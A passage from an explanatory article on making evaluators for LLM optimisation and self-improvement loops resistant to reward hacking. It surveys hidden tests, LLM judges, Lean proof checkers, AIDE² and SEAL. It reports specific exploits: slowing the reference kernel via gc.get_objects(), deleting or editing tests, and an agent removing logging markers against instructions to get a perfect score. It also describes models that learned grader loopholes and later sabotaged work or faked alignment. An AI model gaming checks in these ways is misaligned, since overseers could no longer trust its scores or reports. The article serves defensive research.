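| Reject code that uses `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr` | These can reach files or the evaluator's variables, or disguise code that does | `time.perf_counter = lambda: 0` |
| Compare the code outside the editable block with the original | The candidate may have changed the scoring code | Changes to that code in memory |
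| Run the program twice on the same input and require the same output | A program that guesses may get a lucky score | A lucky guess with a fixed random seed |
| Flag evaluations that finish in microseconds | The program has probably stored the answer | A stored answer returned after a delay |
| Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the LLM can't see | The LLM can't plan an attack on code it hasn't read | Flaws that the search finds by trial and error |

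The evaluator looks for forbidden calls by parsing the program into a tree of operations, so the word `eval` in a comment is not counted as a call. The same method could enforce the ban on `sorted` in the sorting task, though it would also have to look for the list method `.sort()`.

A list of forbidden names stops only the tricks that its author thought of. KernelBench calculates speedup as the reference program's time divided by the candidate's, so slowing down the reference also raises the score. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a hacker used `gc.get_objects()`, a memory-management function, to find the reference program and make it do pointless calculations, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Google's list of forbidden names does not include `gc`. A list of permitted operations is safer if the task needs only a few, as sorting does.

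The same case provides some evidence for hiding the scoring code. None of 49 attackers without access to the code found this trick, while hackers who could read it used the trick twice. But the attackers without access still succeeded 76% of the time on the original evaluator using other tricks. They may have known the code from training, since KernelBench is public. It therefore makes sense to hide the scoring code from the optimiser but show it to the agent that audits it.

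Running a program twice works best if each run starts in a new process, because otherwise the program could save its first answer and return it again. Legitimate programs that use random numbers need a seed from the evaluator, or they will fail this check.

The threshold for flagging a run as suspiciously fast should depend on the least work the task requires. A Python loop takes several microseconds just to read 1,000 numbers, so a sort that finishes in half a microsecond can't be genuine. The bitmap sort takes half a millisecond, a thousand times longer, so it passes this check. It also passes Google's other four checks, because it doesn't interfere with the evaluator.

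### Hidden tests, file changes and LLM judges

After the run, the user can test the winning program on new data, look for changes to the test files, or have an LLM read the code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared all three checks in *EvilGenie*. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem.

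They count a submission as reward hacking if it contains stored answers or if the agent tampered with the tests. They put programs that take a shortcut, such as always returning 0 for large inputs, in a separate category called heuristic solutions.

Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and the other four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed a special case. Three more heuristics passed every hidden test.

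A check for file changes found six cases, all from Gemini. In five, the agent deleted the tests after passing them. In the sixth, it edited the test script, but its program was correct anyway. A file change is reliable evidence that an agent touched the tests, but none of these six helped a wrong program pass.

The LLM judges received the problem and the final code. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. It made four errors on nine ambiguous problems, where the tests contained mistakes or accepted only one of several valid answers. The reported rates imply that only about four of the 12 hacks in the test set came from clear problems, so the judges' record on those problems rests on very few cases. The researchers also did not read most of the programs that no method had flagged.

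Newer work supports the result for short contest programs. *hacktrace* (2026) used an LLM to label shortcuts in programs from a small model. A human audit of 305 cases, done with some help from an LLM, agreed with 97.0% of the labels.

Judges do much worse on longer tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of the hacks that Zhong and colleagues collected, includes a test of GPT-5.4 as a judge. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning but 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 45% of hacks when it read one run at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

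*BenchShield* (2026) reports the worst result. Its judge saw the task, the agent's actions and the outcome, but was right only 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The paper's explanation is that a record of the agent's actions shows what the agent tried, but the scoring code is what shows whether the attempt could have affected the score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) adds that the score alone is not enough either, because an honest program and one that cheats can get the same score. A judge should therefore see both the history of the run and the evaluator.

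When hacks are rare, even a good judge can flag many more honest programs than hacks. Suppose a run produces 1,000 programs, ten of them hacks, and the judge catches 82% of hacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will flag about eight hacks and 50 honest programs. Checking only the winner and its ancestors avoids most of the work of reviewing flagged programs. Using the judge's verdict as part of the score is riskier, because programs can adapt to it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that hacks were much more likely to include an explanation after the code when a judge monitored training.

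### Why hidden tests work better on some tasks

In *EvilGenie*, hidden tests added little to what the judges had already found, whereas in *SpecBench* they revealed gaps of more than 40 percentage points. The difference comes partly from the choice of tests. *EvilGenie* drew its hidden tests at random from the same set as the visible ones, so they missed the same kinds of failure. If a program fails on 5% of such inputs, ten hidden tests will all miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The hidden tests in *SpecBench* differed from the visible ones by combining features.

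The two studies also looked for different things. *SpecBench* includes honest failures in its gap, such as the database whose features didn't work together, while *EvilGenie* does not count them as reward hacking.

For the sorting task, lists from the programmer's logs would be a better hidden test than more lists from `random.sample`, but the test would become less reliable if the optimiser used its results repeatedly.

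### Proof checkers

All these checks can miss a wrong program. When the task is to prove a theorem, the evaluator can instead check every step of the proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the user writes a formal statement and the candidate is a proof of it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so, as with exact arithmetic, there is no error tolerance for a candidate to exploit.

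Georgiev and colleagues used Lean to confirm a construction that AlphaEvolve had found by testing a limited number of primes. The problem concerns a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime and the coordinates wrap around at p. A Kakeya set in this grid contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve's construction needs at most

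p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points.

Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula and wrote a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, then had another system, AlphaProof, translate the proof into Lean. The result improves only the smaller terms of the best earlier formula, but it holds for all of the infinitely many primes of this kind.

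In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. The mathematicians also had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so they checked the proof by hand. They did the same in five dimensions.

This limit has since become much less restrictive. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that automatic translation of proofs into formal code became practical in 2026. Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. An earlier project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

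On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, too many for a person to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

They could do this so quickly partly because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it was added. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an exported copy that can't run any code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

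Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because the Riemann hypothesis can be proved in one line if it is itself assumed as an axiom. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

Lean's reference manual recommends comparator, one of the tools that compared the statements, as the "gold standard" against malicious proofs. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment and checks the exported result outside it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, a pass guarantees that the proof is of the same statement as the user's, uses only the permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's checks. The guarantee depends on there being no relevant bugs in the isolation or the kernel.

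Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of such bugs found in the kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unprompted, but a search can benefit from a bug without any such attempt. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three apparent proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on an older Lean bug, which let a command report success without a complete proof.

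### The right proof of the wrong statement

A bigger problem is that the kernel checks the formal statement, which may not match what the user meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, which includes zero. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

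A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous than a false one, because a false statement has no proof, so the user may notice the mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an AI system that solved a problem Erdős had posed in a weaker form than he intended. Nobody had noticed the error until the system found a trivial proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. These produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 with a formal proof that something was wrong. Many of the rest may be harmless, and the same problem can appear in several versions. Some warnings concern Lean's arithmetic conventions, such as 2 − 3 equalling 0 in ℕ and division by zero giving 0. When the researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements, one model's score rose from zero to three and another's from zero to two.

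The statement may also cover only part of a result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that around 38 of the code files don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that they did, but a reader who sees only that the code passes could easily assume that they do.

Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated ones.

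A correct proof may lack other qualities the user wants. Lean's leaderboard for AI provers uses comparator as its evaluator and, by its own description, does not measure whether the code is readable or reusable.

The same applies to proofs about programs. *EvilGenie* describes a case in which GenProg, an early system for repairing code by evolution, was supposed to fix a sorting program. Its evaluator checked only that the output was in order, so the evolved program returned an empty list. A formal specification with the same omission would let someone prove this program correct. If the specification also requires every number to appear as often in the output as in the input, there can be no valid proof for the program that returns an empty list or for the bitmap sort. Insertion sort would still meet the specification, so the evaluator would also have to measure speed.

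## When the score changes the optimiser itself

If a faulty score selects the bitmap sort, the user gets one bad program, but the optimiser is no worse at its next job. Some systems also use the score to change the optimiser's own code or its model's weights. A faulty score can then affect every job that follows.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a change to itself is beneficial before making it. Such a proof is not feasible for an LLM agent, since even a sensible addition such as a test runner may help in one setting and cause confusion in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a score on a coding benchmark.

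The system starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from the archive reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to become parents. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have blocked that lineage.

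On SWE-bench Verified, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50. The gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 percentage points, almost a third smaller than the 24-point gain on the 50 tasks. The SWE-bench Verified result has no similar check, because it comes from tasks that the search also used to choose agents.

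Much of the improvement was still real. The new agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and they made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. These changes would help almost any coding agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the original score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

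The system relies on the assumption that agents better at coding tasks are also better at improving their own code. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the original agent write all the changes. The gains then tapered off early, which supports the assumption.

A benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a proof, though. Rajan got incorrect fixes past the tests in SWE-bench Verified. *Veritas* (2026) mentions an even worse flaw in the benchmark. The official evaluator trusted the output of tests run in an environment that the agent could modify, so an exploit scored 100% without solving a single task.

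Zhang and colleagues report no malicious behaviour from their agents, but they describe one that gamed a check. In a separate experiment, they asked the system to reduce false claims about tool use, such as an agent saying that it had run tests when it had not. Their check relied on special markers in the agent's logs. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, although its instructions prohibited changing them. It got a perfect score without solving the problem, because the check could no longer detect false claims.

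### AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of failure by using different scores for the agent and for the rule that accepts it. Their system, AIDE², rewrites a simplified version of AIDE. They work for Weco AI, which builds AIDE, so they have an interest in the result.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a program using public scores, then returns one version of its choice. The system scores that version on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks. Each agent has the same dollar budget for a given task, so it can't get a better result by spending more.

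In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The system accepts the rewrite only if it gets a higher grade than the current best agent. An agent that only fits its programs to the public tests should get a poor grade and be replaced. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. A loop that accepted rewrites based on public scores would have kept them.

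The research agent never sees the private grade, but the agent that rewrites the research agent does. Because the rewriting agent uses the same private data for every proposal, its changes can overfit to that data, as can happen with any reused held-out set.

In the main run, which took eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's own engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

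| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code), % | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
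| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are standard errors. The final agent outscores the starting agent on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench but only about one standard error on MLE-Bench, and the two are practically equal on FML-Bench. The weather task was unlike any of the selection tasks, which makes that result look impressive, but it comes from only three runs of a single task.

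The accepted rewrites mostly changed how the agent searches and what it puts in its prompts. The starting agent always worked on its best program and copied the whole history of the run into most prompts. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tried a different strategy on the best program. It also replaced the history with a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for further attempts.

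One mechanism was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program with a lucky score. It penalises scores far from the median of the top candidates, but the penalty never changes the order of the candidates, so it never affected the agent's choice. The mechanism was accepted as part of a rewrite whose overall grade was higher.

Noise may also explain some of the accepted rewrites. The seven raised the grade by 0.075 in total, an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. They warn that one falsely accepted rewrite becomes the new incumbent and can derail the rest of the search, and the outer loop used none of the statistical gates described earlier.

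### Less hacking, for an unknown reason

Reward hacking on GPU kernels fell from 55% to 32% as the agent's code changed. Srikanth and colleagues counted a kernel as reward hacking if it showed a speedup of more than 1.02x when run on its own but lost more than half of that speedup, or crashed, in a training run. The agent from step 47 and the human-built agent each hacked in 39% of cases.

These rates correspond to 21 of the 38 combinations of kernel and training run for the starting agent, 15 each for the step-47 and human-built agents, and 12 for the final agent. The drop from 21 to 12 is fairly large, but the final agent beat the human-built one by only three cases.

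Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is a sentence that the final agent adds to every request for code, containing a reminder that private data will decide the score and a request for a robust solution. Running the final agent without that sentence would be a simple test. The rate could also have fallen because the agent found fewer fast kernels, since a kernel with no speedup of its own can't count as a hack.

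Another change in the final agent was a small patch that stopped one task's private scoring script from crashing on every test case when a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

The repair was welcome, but it's weak evidence of honesty. It could raise the agent's grade by giving credit for the cases that passed, so selection would favour it whether or not the agent was honest. The repair also suggests that the agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran. An agent with that access could cheat, which is why Atinafu and Cohen kept their evaluator outside the agent's folder.

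### Does a better agent improve itself faster?

In the main run of AIDE², the human-built agent proposed every rewrite. The research agents improved, but none took over the rewriting. For progress to accelerate, a better research agent would also have to be better at rewriting research agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call the ignition test. They started six new 50-step runs from the step-47 agent. The step-47 agent proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the human-built agent did in the other three. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The step-47 agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but the runs varied too much for three on each side to settle the question, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

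### Agents that write their own tests

People supply the tasks and scoring code for AIDE². Open-ended work may have no suitable evaluator, and one option is to have the agent write one. *Veritas* explains why this is harder than writing an ordinary program. A coding agent can check a program by running tests, but a new evaluator has no tests because the candidates it will judge do not exist yet.

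Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied what happens when an agent can change both the program and its tests. Their agents wrote programs to play five Atari games and revised the programs and tests over ten rounds. The agents saw the results of their own tests, but not the researchers' separate measurements of how well each program played under slightly different conditions, such as repeated button presses. The researchers call the difference between the test results and these measurements the verifier-deployment gap.

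Seven models each played all five games. In all 35 combinations, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, yet 15 of the programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 gave its Seaquest program a perfect score, but the program earned 0 points in the game, where random play earns 68. Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and later overwrote it. The score of one program for Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball, went from 17.6 points to 7.5, then 18.1, then 12.2, while the agent's own tests passed almost every time.

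An honest mistake can cause such a gap. If an agent wrongly believes that the ball always moves at a certain speed, it may build that mistake into both the program and the tests, so the tests pass even though the program is wrong.

Guo and colleagues express the problem as a limit on any acceptance rule that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a good change and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

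α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and harmful changes give to the same visible result. Suppose that no test result is more than 20 percentage points likelier for good changes than for harmful ones, or the reverse. The two error rates then add up to at least 80%, so one of them must be at least 40%. More careful reasoning about the same results can't remove this limit, but a new test that separates good changes from harmful ones can.

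Their remedy is SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but a hidden audit decides whether to accept a new version. The audit runs the incumbent and the candidate on fixed cases that the agent did not write and cannot see. If b is the incumbent's audit score and c the candidate's, SEAL accepts the candidate when

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|).

Here δ and ρ set how much worse a candidate may be. The agent receives only the audit's decision to accept or reject its version. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests.

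All six models tested on Breakout ended with better average scores with SEAL than without protection. Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Rules that only prevented the agent from weakening its tests, or required its program to beat a trivial one, often made results worse. Showing the agents their audit scores never helped and sometimes hurt. For one model, the average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but its three runs with the sealed audit varied by about 26 points either way.

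These comparisons did not give every method the same number of proposals. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison that did, with four models:

| Acceptance rule | Average final score | Average loss from the best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every version | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Use the agent's own tests and keep the old version after a rejection | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Use the hidden audit and keep the old version after a rejection | 15.4 | 0.4 |

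Most of the gain came from keeping the old version when a new one failed. Doing this with the agent's own tests gained 6.2 points, and the hidden audit added another 1.5. The evidence for an outside audit is therefore weaker than the headline results suggest, though the audit did better than the agent's own tests for three of the four models.

The audit can also lead SEAL to accept a worse version. In one run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected 19 later versions, and the real score stayed at the lower level. The permitted losses can also add up. If ρ is 5% and ten accepted versions in a row each lose that much, an audit score of 20 falls to about 12.

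*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a hidden audit used for many proposals still needs protection against overfitting. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) concludes that a self-improvement loop should run without a human only if it keeps the old version and someone has measured how reliable the evaluator is. The Breakout results support the condition about keeping the old version especially well.

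### Training the model on one problem

In test-time training, a system trains the LLM on the scores of its attempts at one problem, instead of rewriting the agent's code.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, combine this with an archive. At each step, the system draws 32 programs from the archive and asks the model for 16 changes to each. It scores all 512 new programs and adds the valid ones to the archive, as AlphaEvolve would. It then compares each reply with the other 15 replies to the same prompt. In the basic version of this method, called GRPO, a reply with score r has the advantage

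A = (r − m)/s,

where m is the average score of the 16 replies and s is their standard deviation. Training makes the words in a reply more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Training the model on its scores can turn a harmless feature of an evaluator into a flaw. Suppose the sorting optimiser already has a good merge sort and the LLM returns it unchanged. In an ordinary search, this wastes one evaluation. In training, the model learns to copy, because most edits make a good program worse and so score lower than the copy. Wang and colleagues prevent this by giving an unchanged program a score of −0.3 and penalising any program already in the archive.

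Training helped most with a very small model. On the 26-circle packing problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average of 2.35 after 200 steps of training and search, but only 2.10 after 600 steps without training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained and untrained versions both reached about 2.636 and differed only in the fifth decimal place.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned anything general. They took the small model after 150 steps of training on circle packing and used it, without further training, on other mathematical problems. On average, it did better than the original model. They also trained a model by rewarding it only for writing its edits in the right format. That model did no better than an untrained one, so the gains from the real score came from more than better formatting.

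TTT-Discover uses a different training objective, because a user with one problem needs only one excellent program. A method that maximises the average score may prefer safe edits to a risky one that could set a record. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* therefore gives each attempt a weight of

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)),

where R is the attempt's reward and β controls how strongly training favours the best attempts. Ignoring a term that limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, the advantage is w − 1.

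If three attempts have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, subtracting the average reward gives advantages of −1, 0 and 1. With β = 2, the new formula gives about −0.95, −0.65 and 1.60, so training makes the middle attempt less likely and reinforces the best one more strongly. TTT-Discover adjusts β during the run because too high a value early on makes training unstable.

The paper tested each part on a kernel competition, where a shorter running time is better:

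| Weight training | Best time starting from scratch | Best time building on earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 μs | 2,061 μs |
| Average reward | 5,329 μs | 1,986 μs |
| Emphasis on the best attempts | 5,274 μs | 1,203 μs |

The best human kernel took 1,371 μs. Building on earlier programs made the largest difference, and training achieved almost nothing without it. With earlier programs available, training with the new objective cut the time by a further 42%, enough to beat the human record. The archive seems to help by letting a search start from a good program, and training by making the next good edit more likely. Each figure comes from a single run, so smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

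Some of the method's success on other problems came from sampling alone. On a problem posed by Erdős about overlapping sets, AlphaEvolve had lowered an upper bound to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876, but taking the best of 25,600 independent attempts with the same untrained model gave 0.380906.

Training on a score can also teach the model to use whatever the score permits. The winning kernels stored some numbers at half precision to save time. The competition's organisers reviewed the kernels and noted that this was within the rules but could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

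*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training finds more loopholes than search alone. The researchers simulated old versions of 32 real regulations whose loopholes legislators or regulators later closed. A model proposed strategies to raise a score but was not told to look for loopholes. When it found one, the researchers added a rule against it and continued. With the same number of attempts, training rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, while three search methods that left the weights unchanged found 43% to 54%.

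The simulated regulations are very different from code optimisation, and another LLM did the scoring. The result also doesn't imply that users should always avoid training, because a method that is better at finding good programs may also be better at finding loopholes.

### Learning what a flawed grader accepts

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a model learns before it starts to exploit a loophole. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, stop the tests early, or add a file that changes how the tests run. A second, complete set of tests measured whether the programs really worked, but did not affect training.

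At regular points during training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved its problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other LLMs graded the answers. The researchers call the combined ability PRIME, from the initials of their paper's title. It includes judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether it will pass the tests, and explaining how a wrong program could pass.

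These abilities appeared in stages. Correctness judgements passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, predictions of the grader at step 47, and explanations of loopholes at step 103. Frequent hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of programs in two consecutive checks, began at about step 164. The hacking rate eventually reached about 65%, while the share of programs passing the complete tests fell from a peak of 49% to 12%.

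The model's explanations changed too. At step 40, it usually described a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it described 74% of the same hacks as wrong. At one point it wrote that its trick did not sort the list but would pass the tests.

The first two stages are not signs of hacking by themselves. A model that is learning to program should get better at judging programs, and knowing what the tests check can help it write a correct one. The third stage is more specific to hacking, and it came about 60 steps before hacking became frequent.

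The combined score can therefore serve as an early warning of hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high PRIME scores hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low PRIME scores reached 25%. Reading the model's reasoning while it worked gave a weaker warning, because about a third of its knowledge of loopholes appeared only in answers to direct questions.

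Beigi and colleagues then changed the grader. At about step 180, when the model hacked 40% of the time, they made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third. After another 60 steps, it used the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of its programs, depending on which one was left. Its answers about that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before its behaviour changed.

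Training with the complete tests stopped nearly all the hacking, cutting the rate to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score hardly changed. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Fixing the tests had changed the model's behaviour without removing what it had learned about the old flaws.

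This is plausible, since a correct program gets the same reward whether or not the model knows a trick. The comparison between 22 and 164 steps is less clear, because the second model also had more training. A better comparison would use a model trained first on the complete tests and then on the flawed ones.

Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to the three abilities. Removing these directions cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and lowered coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%. It also increased ordinary failures on the flawed tests, so they do not recommend it as a clean fix.

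### Habits that spread beyond the training task

A model trained on a flawed score may also behave differently in tasks unrelated to that score. Beigi and colleagues tested each saved version of their model on questions that other researchers had designed to reveal harmful attitudes and advice. The questions involved no programming or grader. Versions with higher PRIME scores gave more misaligned answers, and a linear fit between the two measures explained 77% of the variation.

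Both measures rose during training, so a strong correlation between them is not surprising. The PRIME score rose about 45 steps earlier, which makes it useful as a warning sign, but something else in the training could have caused both increases. Beigi and colleagues accept that these results do not give a complete causal account.

In 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues, models trained to exploit graders later sabotaged unrelated work, invented harmful goals or pretended to be aligned with their developers' aims. Because these experiments trained the models to exploit graders and then examined their other behaviour, they are more direct evidence that learning to exploit graders can affect that behaviour.

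The evidence comes from models that had learned to hack regularly, so it doesn't show that a few hundred dollars of training on a sound geometry problem would make a model dangerous. But useful habits can spread too. Wang and colleagues found that practice on circle packing helped on other problems. They suggest extending this kind of training to many tasks at once, which would make flaws in any one evaluator matter more.

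A user who wants only one program can delete the trained weights after the run. The next job then starts from the original model, without anything the trained model learned about the evaluator, but hacks left in a shared archive could still spread to the new job through its prompts. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) leaves less to delete because it trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, and the larger model that writes the programs stays unchanged.

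## Where these loops have improved the real objective

Many of the gains described so far shrank or disappeared when measured outside the loop. Others remained, including a few that Google now relies on in its data centres.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

The best-documented case is a scheduling rule for Borg, the Google system that decides which machine in a data centre runs each job. A job that fills a machine's memory can leave processors that no other job can use. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite the existing function that ranks the machines.

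The winning function is very short. If c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so machines where the job takes similar shares of both resources tend to score higher. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free scores −3, while one with 16 processors and 20 GB free scores about −4.6, because the job would leave 12 processors free but only 4 GB of memory.

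The proxy score came from a simulator that used past workloads. Before deployment, the team tested the function on recent workloads not used in the search. After deployment, measurements across Google's fleet matched the simulator's results. The function recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

The search could also do little damage. Borg uses the function to rank only machines that can run the job, so even a terrible function can't send a job to a machine that is too small for it.

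The second case is closer to the kernel benchmarks. A chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the matrices' shapes. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size for a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The score was the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's actual users, used half the shapes for the search and held back the rest.

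The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the form of Amdahl's law given earlier, a 1.23-times speedup saves 1% of the total if the kernel takes about 5% of the training time. The white paper does not explain how the team arrived at the 1%.

KernelBench also scored kernels by timing them alone, and that score often failed. It worked better here because the shapes came from real use and AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, not the calculation, so it could not, for example, disable gradients.

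The white paper describes two more engineering cases. All the figures in this table are Google's own:

| Case | Proxy score | Real objective | Check outside the search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Results in a simulator | Usable computing capacity | Recent workloads, then the whole fleet | 0.7% of capacity |
| Gemini kernel | Running time on half the matrix shapes | Shorter training | The other half of the shapes | 23% faster kernel, 1% less training time |
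| TPU circuit | Chip area and power | A smaller, more efficient chip | Review by the chip's designers | No figure given |
| Attention code for GPUs | Running time in one configuration | A faster model in use | Experts confirmed that it is correct for all inputs | 32% faster kernel, 15% faster surrounding code |

The circuit is the weakest of the four examples. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that a later tool in the design process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. For the attention code, the paper gives no speedup figure for the whole model.

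### Later reports from Google and its customers

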